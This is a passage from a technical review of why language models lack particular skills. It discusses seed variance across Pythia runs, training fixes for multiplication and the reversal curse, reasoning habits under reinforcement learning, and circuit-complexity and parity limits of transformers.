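Real skills could fall in any of these rows. Two skills that need the same attention pattern will tend to appear together, while a model that learns one of two grammatical rules that fit the same sentences will tend not to learn the other. The Pythia runs could help to measure this, because all four of Baherwani and colleagues' tests were run on the same models. Counting the runs that have one skill without the other would replace the assumption with data, although ten runs per size would give only a rough estimate.

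The problem also remains when success rates are high. If each run has a 90 per cent chance of learning each of two skills, independently, then a set of ten runs has about a 36 per cent chance of including one run that learned only the first skill and another that learned only the second. Anyone who reports such a pair should say how many runs they examined to find it.

### How much do whole runs differ?

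The clusters appear in tasks that researchers chose because models often fail them. Repeated runs look more alike on broader tests. Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that language-model training is "largely stable", because accuracy was similar across seeds and followed much the same course during training. Only two of the fifty runs were outliers, both with 410 million parameters. Their loss spiked during training and their scores dropped on several tests, so they had a general problem rather than a gap in one skill.

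Runs with similar scores can give different answers to the same questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often runs chose the same answer on two sets of science questions, using a statistic called kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was about 0.5 at the end of training. If two runs would agree by chance on a quarter of the questions, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75, or about 63 per cent. At most one of them can be right on each of the remaining questions. A researcher who chose questions after seeing the answers could probably find a double dissociation between almost any two of these runs.

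How much runs with different seeds disagree depends on model size and the stage of training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of five Pythia runs at each model size. The runs first became more alike as they learned how common each word is. They then moved apart between about 256 and 2,000 steps, even though every run kept getting better at prediction. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended up roughly as far apart as they had started.

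By the end of training, the runs' predictions agreed most on frequent words and function words such as "the" and "of", but they differed more on rare words than they had before training. This suggests that a gap in knowledge of uncommon subjects is more likely to depend on the seed than a gap in basic grammar, though Fehlauer and colleagues measured predictions, not knowledge.

Benchmark scores can vary more than the loss. According to *Physics of Language Models* (2025), accuracy varied greatly among eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, and substantial differences remained even when the data was in the same order in every run. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, were relatively stable. How much the seed appears to matter therefore depends on the test, and short benchmarks add noise of their own.

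Seed effects can also be larger than the effects researchers want to measure. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports on models with 3 billion parameters, some of which were trained briefly on artificial data before ordinary text. Across three seeds, the extra training changed the score on the grammar test BLiMP by between −0.3 and +0.9 percentage points, while the models without it differed from one another by up to 1.6 points. A study with one run of each kind could have found either a benefit or a harm. Word-for-word text retrieval improved for two seeds and declined slightly for the third, but the effect on each category of downstream (applied) tasks had the same direction for all three.

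### Repeated runs of larger models

Few collections of repeated runs include models with more than a few billion parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues list 25 finished versions of BERT and ten runs of GPT-2 models with up to 355 million parameters. They also mention ten runs of Llama-2-7B, each trained on 210 billion tokens, but the checkpoints from those runs are not public.

The most ambitious public collection is Delphi, from the open-research community Marin. *Meta Models* (2026) describes its 88 runs, which include three seeds trained with 10²¹ arithmetic operations, three with 10²² and a single run with 10²³. Marin's model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* lists the 10²³ run as having 25 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens. Three runs can reveal a large difference between seeds, but they can't establish whether outcomes fall into two clusters. If a tenth of runs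 fail to learn a skill, three runs will all learn it 73 per cent of the time.

Nothing comparable is public for the most capable commercial models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) acknowledges that most models come without repeated seeds or training checkpoints. It adds that existing models are a poor sample of possible models, because research and commercial interests determine what developers train.

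Trends in smaller models are only an indirect guide to larger ones. In the public model families that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared across seeds, making the models ten times larger reduced a measure of their disagreement by roughly 27 to 37 per cent. In the small character-level models they trained themselves, it reduced the measure by only about 17 per cent. If the trend in the public families continued, models a thousand times larger would still disagree a quarter to two-fifths as much. But this measure is an average over ordinary text, so it could fall steadily even if some runs still produced a few skills that others did not. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest looking for such differences among the skills that models of a given size have only just begun to learn. When a developer trains a flagship model once and it lacks one of those skills, people outside the company, and perhaps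 those inside it, don't know whether a second run would have produced it.

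## Closing a gap by changing only the training

Researchers can retrain a model with a new seed and rely on chance, or they can deliberately change the data, the objective or the order of training. The architecture stays the same in both cases, so a success proves that it can support the skill, but a failure is only weak evidence that it can't.

Closing a gap by changing only the training is weaker evidence about what caused the gap than it seems. Extra examples may give a model a skill that it originally lacked for some other reason, just as glasses correct short sight that has another cause. To learn what a training change contributed, researchers need control runs that leave out one ingredient at a time.

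### Which digits of a product a transformer fails to learn

GPT-3 multiplied poorly, and Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) report in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* that GPT-4 still failed at multiplying two four-digit numbers. To find out why, they trained a tiny transformer with two layers and four attention heads per layer from scratch. In its 80,800 training examples, every number was written backwards, starting with the units digit.

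Let a₀ to a₃ be the digits of one number and b₀ to b₃ those of the other, with the units first. Long multiplication finds each digit of the answer from a running sum:

sₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ, summed over all i and j with i + j = k

ĉₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁

The last digit of ĉₖ is the answer digit cₖ, and the rest is the carry, rₖ. The table shows the steps for 8,331 × 5,015 = 41,779,965. Its last column gives the result of ordinary training, in which the examples contain only the two numbers and the answer.

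| Answer digit | Products to add | Carry from before | Running sum | Digit written | Does the model learn it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c₀ | 1×5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | Early |
| c₁ | 3×5 + 1×1 | 0 | 16 | 6 | Early |
| c₂ | 3×5 + 3×1 + 1×0 | 1 | 19 | 9 | Later |
| c₃ | 8×5 + 3×1 + 3×0 + 1×5 | 1 | 49 | 9 | Never |
| c₄ | 8×1 + 3×0 + 3×5 | 4 | 27 | 7 | Never |
| c₅ | 8×0 + 3×5 | 2 | 17 | 7 | Never |
| c₆ | 8×5 | 1 | 41 | 1 | Never |
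| c₇ | none | 4 | 4 | 4 | Early |

The units digit depends on only two of the eight input digits, while c₃ depends on all eight. To predict c₃, the model has to combine information from the whole input in one place, which Bai and colleagues call a long-range dependency. The next three digits have fewer products of their own, but their carries depend on all the earlier products. The leading digit, c₇, is probably easy because the model already has c₆ by then. A rough estimate, 8.3 × 5.0 ≈ 41, is enough to get the 4.

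Under ordinary training, the model got about 81 per cent of digits right but less than 1 per cent of whole answers. It got only about 1 per cent of its own training examples right, so it had not memorised them. Extending training from 13 to 60 passes through the data made no difference, and a model with 12 layers and eight heads per layer did no better. Bai and colleagues conclude that training gets stuck in a local optimum, a setting of the weights from which no small change reduces the error.

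The same two-layer architecture succeeded when the training examples initially included the intermediate steps. For example, 12 × 34 was followed by 48 + 360 and then the answer, 408. With each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of these steps, until only the question and the answer remained. The finished model multiplied four-digit numbers without writing out any intermediate steps and got all 1,000 test problems right.

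In this model, each first-layer head attends to one digit from each number and stores information about the pair at the current position in the text. Second-layer heads then collect the pairs needed for each prediction. To predict c₂, they attend to a position that holds a₂ with b₀, another that holds a₁ with b₁ and a₀ with b₂, and others that hold the pairs behind the carry. A simple linear formula could recover the running sum much more accurately from this model's activity than from the failed model's.

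The successful model also represents digits in a regular pattern. In a three-dimensional view of its activity, the even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits another, while the failed model shows no obvious pattern. The study doesn't test whether multiplication requires this arrangement. The evidence for the stored pairs is more useful because it led to a prediction about how to fix ordinary training.

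If the failed model lacks the running sum, rewarding it for representing the running sum should help. Bai and colleagues therefore returned to examples without any working and added a term to the loss:

loss = prediction loss + λ × average of (z − ĉₖ)²

Here z is an estimate of the running sum, computed from a second-layer head with a linear formula. The researchers used two such heads and averaged over all eight digits. As before, the model learned c₀, c₁ and c₇ first, but this time it went on to learn the middle digits, finishing with c₅.

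| Training | Model | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 2 layers, 4 heads | Under 1% |
| Question and answer only | 12 layers, 8 heads | Under 1% |
| Working included, then gradually removed | 2 layers, 4 heads | 100% |
| Question and answer, with the added loss | 2 layers, 4 heads | 99% |

The two-layer architecture can therefore multiply four-digit numbers, and it failed because ordinary training didn't find suitable weights. The title's "can't" is too strong even for ordinary training, since Bai and colleagues cite a two-billion-parameter model that reached 95 per cent after fine-tuning (further training on the task). Their 12-layer model also failed, which shows that more layers didn't help with this amount of data, but is little evidence about much larger models trained on more examples.

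### Does the added training supply what the architecture lacks?

The added loss supplies the method of long multiplication, since someone who already knows how to multiply has to calculate the running sums. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the architecture would find the method from questions and answers alone. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that their remedy applies only to this task.

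But the critic can't conclude that the architecture was unable to carry out the method. The linear formulas are used only to calculate the extra loss. The model doesn't use them to answer, and it has the same layers and connections as the model that failed. Choosing a network's weights by hand, as in the XOR example with k = 2, would also prove that a solution exists, but would provide no evidence about learning.

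Training changes differ in how much of the solution they provide. The added loss supplies eight intermediate numbers per problem, and the written working supplies the partial products as well. Neither specifies where the attention heads should attend, yet both models developed similar ways of storing and collecting pairs of digits. People also learn long multiplication from a teacher, so needing instruction does not by itself show that an architecture is unsuitable. But a model that needs new instructions for every skill is a poor learner, and a different architecture might need fewer.

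### Teaching a model to check and backtrack

A training change can also close a gap without supplying correct answers. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared two transformers with about 3 billion parameters each, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on a number game called Countdown. The player combines given numbers with the four basic operations to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

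Both models received the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. They started with similarly low scores. After about 30 steps, Qwen began to write longer and more accurate answers. Its final score was about 60 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent for Llama.

Gandhi and colleagues counted how often the models' answers showed four habits: checking results, backtracking from a failed attempt, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before reinforcement learning began. This could explain the gap, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that already appears in some of a model's successful attempts.

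Researchers briefly trained Llama on worked examples that another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written to display particular habits. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded the original Qwen when the examples included backtracking. When the examples displayed all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened the other two.

The controls strengthen this evidence. When the reasoning in the training examples was empty, or was filled with meaningless tokens to match the length of the real examples, Llama reached only about 30 to 35 per cent, so practice at writing longer answers was not enough. When the examples showed the right habits but all reached wrong answers, Llama did as well as with correct ones. It could learn from a failed solution to try an idea, check it and try another, and the later rewards favoured the attempts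 that succeeded.

The worked examples all came from Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried more general mathematical text. They prepared two sets of 8.3 million tokens, one rich in the four habits and a control set with few of them. The same Qwen model rewrote both sets into a common format, so its writing style alone can't explain a difference in results. After further training on the first set, Llama again improved about as much as Qwen did under reinforcement learning. It improved little after training on the control set.

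Llama's architecture could therefore support the better performance, and the same reinforcement learning was enough once Llama had suitable habits. The cause of the original difference in habits is less certain, because Qwen and Llama differ in pretraining data and design details, and the experiment changed only Llama's later training. The experiment also covered only one game, in which answers are easy to check.

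### Formal derivations before language

The effects of a training change can depend on when it happens. In *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026), the researchers trained models on formal logic before any ordinary text. All the models had the same 14-layer transformer architecture with 254 million parameters. They generated derivations from 247 patterns of inference, such as "if P then Q; P; therefore Q", and trained a model to supply the next step in a derivation.

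After about 2.5 billion tokens of this, they discarded the parts specific to the logical symbols and kept the layers between them. They then trained the whole model on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Other models were first trained on nested brackets or on procedures such as sorting, and a baseline was trained only on the web text.

The comparison used 17 of the short tasks that Liu and colleagues had designed for studying the order in which skills emerge.

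| Training before ordinary text | Average accuracy at the end |
|---|---|
| Formal derivations | 87.4% |
| Brackets | 80.3% |
| None | 77.3% |
| Sorting and similar procedures | 76.8% |

The extra training time can't explain the result, because the sorting model had about as much extra training and finished slightly below the baseline. The models scored almost the same on broader measures, so a developer who looked only at those would have missed most of the difference. All four models reached about 80 per cent on the grammar test BLiMP within 10 to 25 billion tokens of text. Perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model's predictions are, was 11.07 after logic training and 11.18 without it.

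Cheng and colleagues also report that the logic-trained model reached an average of 80 per cent with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the baseline. This figure is less reliable. The baseline finished at 77.3 per cent, so if both figures describe the same average, it must have reached 80 per cent earlier and then fallen. If the average varies this much between checkpoints, the number of tokens saved is uncertain. The choice of tasks may also favour early symbolic training, since they kept only those on which at least one of the models with such training reached 80 per cent.

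At the end of training, the logic-trained model still differed internally from the baseline, especially in its middle layers. Its activity varied along fewer independent directions, and with about a third of its weights removed it performed as well as the intact baseline. These differences resemble the effects of a sensitive period but don't establish one, because average scores on the short tasks were still rising and the baseline might have caught up with more text or with logic later in training.

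### Facts that models learn in only one direction

Researchers disagree more sharply about the *reversal curse*, in which a model that learns "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" may be unable to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Berglund, Tong and colleagues demonstrated this in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and then asked about each person in both directions.

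| Order of the training statement | Correct in the same direction | Correct in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When a model trained on statements that put the name before the description was later given the description, it assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random one. Larger models, more paraphrases and examples of other facts in both orders didn't help. But models could reverse a fact that appeared in the prompt, so the problem lies in how training stores facts and how the model retrieves them, not in a general inability to understand the reversed question.

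Tests on facts about real people give less direct evidence. GPT-4 named celebrities' parents 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parents it had identified, it named the child only 33 per cent of the time. The comparison favours the first direction because Berglund and colleagues included only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent. GPT-4's training may also have made it less likely to discuss private individuals, but Llama models without such training showed a similar gap.

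A reverse question also has to be fair. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a sentence doesn't always produce a valid inverse. For example, "Rex is a dog" doesn't mean that a dog is Rex. A fair test needs matching relations, such as "mother of" and "child of", and a fact that identifies the answer.

### Is the objective or the data to blame?

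One explanation for the reversal curse is the training objective. Predicting the next token in "A is B" trains a model to produce B after A, but never to produce A from B. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, which was trained to fill in blanks. On a reversal test built from names and descriptions, GLM scored about 80 per cent and Llama scored 0. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. This improvement is better evidence than the comparison, because GLM and Llama differ in more than their objectives.

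In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) isolated the relevant part of the training by placing a copy of each sentence, with some words hidden, before the complete sentence. The model still predicted one token at a time from left to right, but it could use the later term, B, in the incomplete copy to predict the earlier term, A, in the complete one. Its accuracy on reversed questions was 99.5 per cent for artificial symbols, 45.0 per cent for invented celebrities and 16.7 per cent for comparisons between nonsense words. Standard next-token training scored near zero on all three.

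When the training hid other words but never A, accuracy fell to zero on every dataset. The model therefore had to practise predicting A, not just train on incomplete sentences. BERT-style models, which can use words on both sides of a gap, did better on all three datasets but also failed without this practice.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then examined how the successful models stored the facts. The internal activity for "A is B" remained far from the activity for its reverse, and using a linear test, they found no consistent operation that turned one into the other. The models seemed to store the two statements as separate facts, although the test could have missed a more complex connection. A model can therefore pass a reversal test without learning that the two statements express the same fact.

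Another way to supply the missing direction is to change the data. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once normally and once with its words in reverse order. On an artificial task with two-word names, this raised accuracy from 0 to 95.8 per cent. With five-word names, accuracy reached only 2.0 per cent, because the method also reversed the words within each name. Keeping each name intact raised accuracy to 100 per cent at every name length.

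On invented biographies, the same method raised recall of a person's full name from 0 to 99 per cent when the question gave all the other details, but recall stayed at zero when the question gave only a birth date. Golovneva and colleagues suggest that the model associates the name with all the details jointly, so one detail isn't enough to retrieve it. For real celebrities, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained this way named the child of a given parent in 3.6 per cent of cases, compared with 0.9 per cent after the same amount of ordinary training.

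The critic's objection applies more strongly here than to multiplication. A model that has seen a fact in both directions doesn't need to infer one from the other. Training on reversed data shows that the architecture can store both directions, but not that it can learn the general rule.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, tried to avoid this problem. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 invented couples. Besides statements such as "the name of Alice's husband is Bob", the data included statements that add no information, such as "the name of Bob is Bob" and "the wife of Alice's husband is Alice". The model was never trained on questions such as who Bob's wife is, but its accuracy on them rose from about zero to about 50 per cent.

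They also prove that such statements can work in a one-layer transformer. A simplified table for one couple illustrates this, with each entry showing how strongly a name in the question prompts the model to produce a name in the answer.

| | Question names Alice | Question names Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is Alice | 1 | x |
| Answer is Bob | 1 | 1 |

The original fact sets the lower-left entry, and the identity statements set the two entries where the names match. No example sets x, the link from Bob to Alice. Ma and colleagues show that gradient descent favours a table whose independent patterns have the smallest total strength. That total is about 2.24 when x = 0 and falls to its minimum of 2 when x = 1, so training fills in the link. Without the identity statements, the total is smallest, at 1, when every entry except the original fact is zero, so the link does not form.

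The proof assumes that the model represents "husband" and "wife" as exact opposites, which isn't quite true of real models. The Llama model often learned a shortcut and answered "Bob" when asked for Bob's wife. Statements in the simpler form "the name of Alice is Alice" didn't help it. The successful form gave the model practice at producing Alice's name after "the wife of", which agrees with Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that the model has to learn to predict A. The identity statements therefore reveal less than reversed facts do, but they still prepare the model for the form of the test.

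### Is the architecture to blame?

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue that transformers lack a suitable way to form and connect concepts. They first gave each person a single symbol and trained transformers on many facts about some people in both directions and facts about others in only one. The models learned to supply the missing direction well, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. This score is 1 when the right answer always comes first and 0.5 when it always comes second.

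Wang and Sun then gave each person a two-token name, like a first name and a surname. Accuracy fell to 0.0 per cent, regardless of the model's depth. They suggest that the model forms one representation of a person when it reads the name and another when it has to produce it, and fails to connect the two.

They add that similar names interfere with each other during training. If α and β are the activities of the neurons that represent two people, and gₐ and g_b are the corrections their representations need, a training step of size η changes the first person's representation by

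−η [(α·α) gₐ + (α·β) g_b]

With α = (1, 1, 0) and β = (0, 1, 1), α·α is 2 and α·β is 1, so the other person's correction moves the first person's representation half as much as the first person's own correction does. If the two sets of neurons didn't overlap, α·β would be zero.

To reduce both problems, Wang and Sun built a model that predicts an internal representation of the next concept instead of the tokens of its name. It learned to reverse facts without seeing them in the reverse direction, although it did worse with more layers or when more people shared a name. Replacing one layer with a memory layer that keeps different names more separate improved the results considerably. But the design also changes the objective, so the architecture alone can't explain its success. It also relies on the designers' knowledge of where the concepts are, and Wang and Sun acknowledge that they tailored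 it to this task.

Their own experiment with single symbols is evidence that a transformer can learn the rule of reversal. Much of the difficulty seems to come from the names. Ma and colleagues found the same pattern with their identity statements, which brought accuracy to nearly 100 per cent for one-token names but only 10 per cent for three-token names.

By 2026, several training methods had produced correct reversals in ordinary transformers, so the architecture doesn't prevent them. Researchers still dispute whether it makes the general rule unusually hard to learn from ordinary text. A useful test would be to add identity statements to Wang and Sun's data with two-token names, on which their unmodified transformers scored zero. If those transformers then learned to reverse new facts, the case for a special architecture would be weaker. If they failed, that would fit Wang and Sun's explanation,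 but other training might still succeed.

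## What the architecture rules out or makes hard to learn

A mathematical argument can prove that an architecture lacks a skill, as it did for the XOR network with k = 1, whereas failed training runs can't. Similar arguments exist for transformers, and they are the strongest reason to attribute a capability gap to the architecture.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

The arguments treat a transformer as a logic circuit, a network of gates that each take in zeros and ones and output a single zero or one. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and a majority gate outputs 1 if most of them are. The *depth* of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path through it. A problem belongs to the class TC⁰ if circuits of such gates can solve it for inputs of every length n, with a depth that doesn't increase with n and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed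 power of n.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, prove that a transformer answering in a single pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. Each layer processes every position of the text at once. A longer text gives each layer more to do in parallel but doesn't add layers, so a circuit that imitates the transformer gets wider but not deeper. The proof holds for any setting of the weights, so training cannot remove this limit.

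Suppose someone rearranges five cups n times and a model has to say where each cup ends up. Following the rearrangements one at a time takes n steps. Two rearrangements in a row are equivalent to a single one, so a parallel computer can combine them in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in about log₂ n rounds, which is 7 for 128 rearrangements and 20 for a million. The number of rounds still grows with n, and computer scientists generally believe that no method of fixed depth exists.

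They haven't proved it, however. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, point out that TC⁰ might even contain every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a power of n). Merrill and Sabharwal assume that it doesn't when they list problems that a transformer can't solve in one pass, such as systems of linear equations.

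The limit also applies only to sufficiently long inputs. A model with a few dozen layers may have enough for 20 rounds, and with the right weights it could then follow a million rearrangements in one pass. The proof therefore doesn't explain why a particular model fails at a particular length.

What a transformer can compute also depends on its numerical precision. Merrill and Sabharwal let the number of bits in each of the model's internal numbers grow in proportion to log n. Real models use a fixed number of bits, and Kolaitis and Sengupta report that such transformers can solve only problems in a smaller class, whose circuits have no majority gates. Those circuits provably can't decide, at every length, whether most digits of a string are ones. Yet Hahn and Rofin (2024) note in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that transformers learn this task well and can extend it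 to longer strings. A proven limit may therefore affect only inputs far longer than those anyone tests.

Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. Parallel processing makes it practical to train on huge amounts of text, so developers may be accepting these limits in exchange for scale.

### How written steps extend the limit

The proof covers a transformer that doesn't read its own output. When a model writes out intermediate steps (a *chain of thought*), each new token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the computation gets deeper with every token although the layers and weights stay the same. A model tracking the cups can write down their arrangement after each change, which makes each step easy.

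In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) work out how the expressive power transformers gain from chain of thought depends on the number of steps.

| Written steps for an input of length n | Example for n = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | About 10 | Little or nothing more |
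| Proportional to n | About 1,000 | At least every task that needs only a fixed amount of memory, such as following the cups |
| Any power of n | A million, for n² | Exactly the yes-or-no problems solvable in polynomial time |

The last two rows assume an idealised form of attention and a small change to the standard design. They show only that suitable weights exist.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested small transformers on a problem like the cups problem. The problem allows 60 of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects, so a guess is right one time in 60. They define a task's *ceiling* as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach, and they claim that this task's ceiling equals the guessing rate once the input is long enough. That claim must also depend on the unproven assumption about TC⁰, since tracking the rearrangements takes only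 polynomial time.

Four-layer transformers that learned to write a step for each rearrangement solved inputs of every length from 8 to 128. Models trained to answer immediately did well on short inputs, but their accuracy dropped sharply on longer ones. In models with more layers, the drop came at longer lengths. Writing fewer steps than there were rearrangements was not enough. These results fit the theory, but the theory doesn't give the length at which a four-layer model must fail, so training may have missed a solution that exists for some of these models.

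When He and colleagues erased the chains of thought of models trained to write them, accuracy fell to chance, even on easier versions of the task that a shallow circuit could at least partly solve. Erasing a chain, like ablating a component, therefore shows what the trained model relied on, which may be less than its architecture could do in one pass. Open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters lost 52 to 82 percentage points of accuracy on mathematics problems without their chains. The same caution applies to these results, especially because nobody knows how well the models' architectures could do on those problems in one pass.

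A claim that a transformer can't do something is thus incomplete unless it says how many passes the model gets.

### Parity and sensitive functions

Transformers can perform some tasks in a single pass but still have trouble learning them. One is computing the *parity* of a string of zeros and ones, which is whether it has an odd number of ones (XOR is the two-digit case). A circuit in TC⁰ can compute parity by counting the ones. In 2022 Chiang and Cholak built a transformer by hand that computes it, but they found that gradient descent didn't arrive at such a solution. According to Hahn and Rofin, transformers in experiments have consistently struggled to learn parity and failed on strings longer than those they trained on. Older recurrent networks, which read one digit at a time, learned it easily and handled longer strings.

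Hahn and Rofin explain the difficulty through *sensitivity*. For a string x, let s(x) be the number of digits that would each change the answer if flipped. The average sensitivity of a task at length n is

average sensitivity = (1/2ⁿ) Σ s(x), summed over all strings x of length n

| Task | Average sensitivity | Value for n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of all the digits | n | 100 |
| Whether most digits are ones | About 0.8√n | 8 |
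| Parity of three particular digits | 3 | 3 |
| Naming the first digit | 1 | 1 |

Attention averages over positions, so a single digit in a long string usually has a small effect on the result. To compute parity, the network has to magnify that effect until it flips the answer. It can use layer normalisation, a standard step that divides a layer's activity by its spread. If the spread is 0.001, the division multiplies any difference by 1,000. But a slight change to the weights might raise the spread to 0.01, which cuts the multiplier to 100, and the answer may then no longer change when a single digit does.

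Hahn and Rofin prove that any transformer that computes parity is this fragile on long strings. Suppose the answers are +1 and −1. Let T be the network's output and T′ its output after a tiny random change to its weights. For very long strings, and a network much wider than it is deep,

average of (T′ − T)² ≥ approximately (average sensitivity) / n

For parity, the right-hand side is 1, which is the error of a network that always outputs 0. For the other tasks in the table, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as the strings get longer.

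A solution for parity is therefore a *sharp minimum*, where the loss is low at the right weights and high almost everywhere around them. Such solutions fill very little of the weight space, so a random start is unlikely to be near one. Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, and a solution this narrow probably has little effect on the slope further away.

To test the theory, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on parity and three less sensitive tasks at lengths from 4 to 30, with ten random starts for each. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, while for the other tasks it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In runs that learned parity at length 25, sharpness jumped just as the loss fell to zero. The researchers discarded runs that didn't learn the task, so these results don't show how often training succeeded.

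Writing out intermediate steps removes the difficulty with parity. If the model writes the parity of the digits so far, each step depends only on the previous parity and the next digit, so sensitivity stays low however long the string is. With these steps, the loss minima stayed flat even at lengths of around 300. The circuit proofs alone don't explain why the steps help, because they don't rule out a transformer computing parity in one pass.

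The architecture also influences what a model infers from incomplete data. Hahn and Rofin randomly labelled all 1,024 strings of ten binary digits and trained transformers on between 128 and 512 of them. The transformers labelled the remaining strings in a way that made the learned functions less sensitive than the original ones. The same architecture can therefore help a model learn one skill and hinder it on another, depending on whether the true rule has low sensitivity.

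The theorem applies to very long strings and to encoders, in which every position can attend to every other. Most current language models are decoders, in which positions can attend only to earlier ones. The theorem also describes the shape of the loss but not the path that training takes, so although it gives a good reason to expect failure on long strings, it doesn't prove that training must fail.

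### Learning where to attend

Parity over a few digits has low sensitivity, but the model still has to discover which digits matter. In the Pythia language models, new skills appeared when attention heads learned the right patterns, so Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial tasks with a known correct attention pattern to see what makes such a pattern hard to learn.

In the *linear-map* task, the model receives 16 binary digits and has to produce 16 more. Each output digit is the parity of three particular input digits, and the choice of digits stays the same throughout training:

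y = Ax mod 2

Here x is the input, y is the output, and each row of the table A has three ones that mark the digits to add. A one-layer transformer with eight heads learned the rows abruptly, at different times. In one such jump, two heads that had spread their attention roughly evenly came to focus on the digits of a single row. The order in which the model learned the rows depended on the random seed.

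Baherwani and colleagues then varied the number of digits in the input and in each sum. With 8 input digits, the model could learn sums over any number of them. With 16, sums over about half the digits were the hardest. With 32, it almost always failed to learn the sums within 10,000 steps unless each included only one digit or all of them. Part of the reason may be the number of possible patterns. There are 560 ways to choose 3 digits from 16, 12,870 to choose 8 from 16, and about 600 million to choose 16 from 32.

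The model may have succeeded with all 32 digits without computing parity, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the difficulty of parity. When every sum includes every digit, all the output digits are the same, so the model can get 31 of the 32 right by copying the one before.

The second task used cellular automata, which are rows of coloured cells that change step by step. A rule determines each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. There are many possible rules, and the model has to work out from earlier steps which one applies. The attention pattern needed is simple, but it became harder to find as the rows got longer. With 512 cells in a row, no model made progress in 10,000 training steps.

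Baherwani and colleagues then raised every head's attention scores for the correct positions. With this change, the models began to learn the cellular automata after about 100 steps, whatever the length of the row. On a linear map with eight digits in each sum, a model had made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but learning it now took fewer than 1,000. As in the multiplication study, the researchers had supplied part of the solution. But the rest of the network learned quickly, so the main obstacle was finding which positions to attend to.

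Changing the architecture affected the two tasks differently.

| Change | Linear map | Cellular automata with many rules |
|---|---|---|
| More heads of the same size | Better | Better |
| Many very small heads, same total width | Still learns quickly | Slower |
| More layers | No better, or much worse | Better |
| MLP-Mixer in place of the transformer | Much better | Worse |

Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a pattern independently, so more heads make success more likely. On the cellular automata, each head probably also needs enough capacity to store information about the rule.

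One layer was enough to learn the linear map, but models with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn it within 10,000 steps. The deeper models could almost certainly represent the one-layer solution, because a transformer layer can pass its input on nearly unchanged. For cellular automata with many rules, one layer was too few, and adding layers helped. The shallow design therefore did better on one task and worse on the other, but only its failure on the automata suggests a limit on what the design can compute.

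MLP-Mixer replaces attention with learned weights that mix the positions in the same way for every input. It learned the linear map about ten times as fast as the transformer. With 32 digits, it was the only one of seven designs, including the transformer, Mamba and RWKV, to make progress. The task suits MLP-Mixer because the relevant positions never change. It did worse than the transformer on the cellular automata, probably because it has to learn the same three-cell window separately at each position. In ordinary text, the relevant word can be anywhere, so success on this task doesn't make MLP-Mixer a better design for language.

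Changing the data can also affect when skills appear. Baherwani and colleagues trained language models with 160 million parameters on nested brackets or cellular automata before ordinary text. The models generally learned sooner to complete a word that had appeared earlier in the text, but showed no consistent gain in continuing numbered lists. These results are preliminary because the study used only four seeds and the timing varied so much between runs.

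### Long training and shared layers

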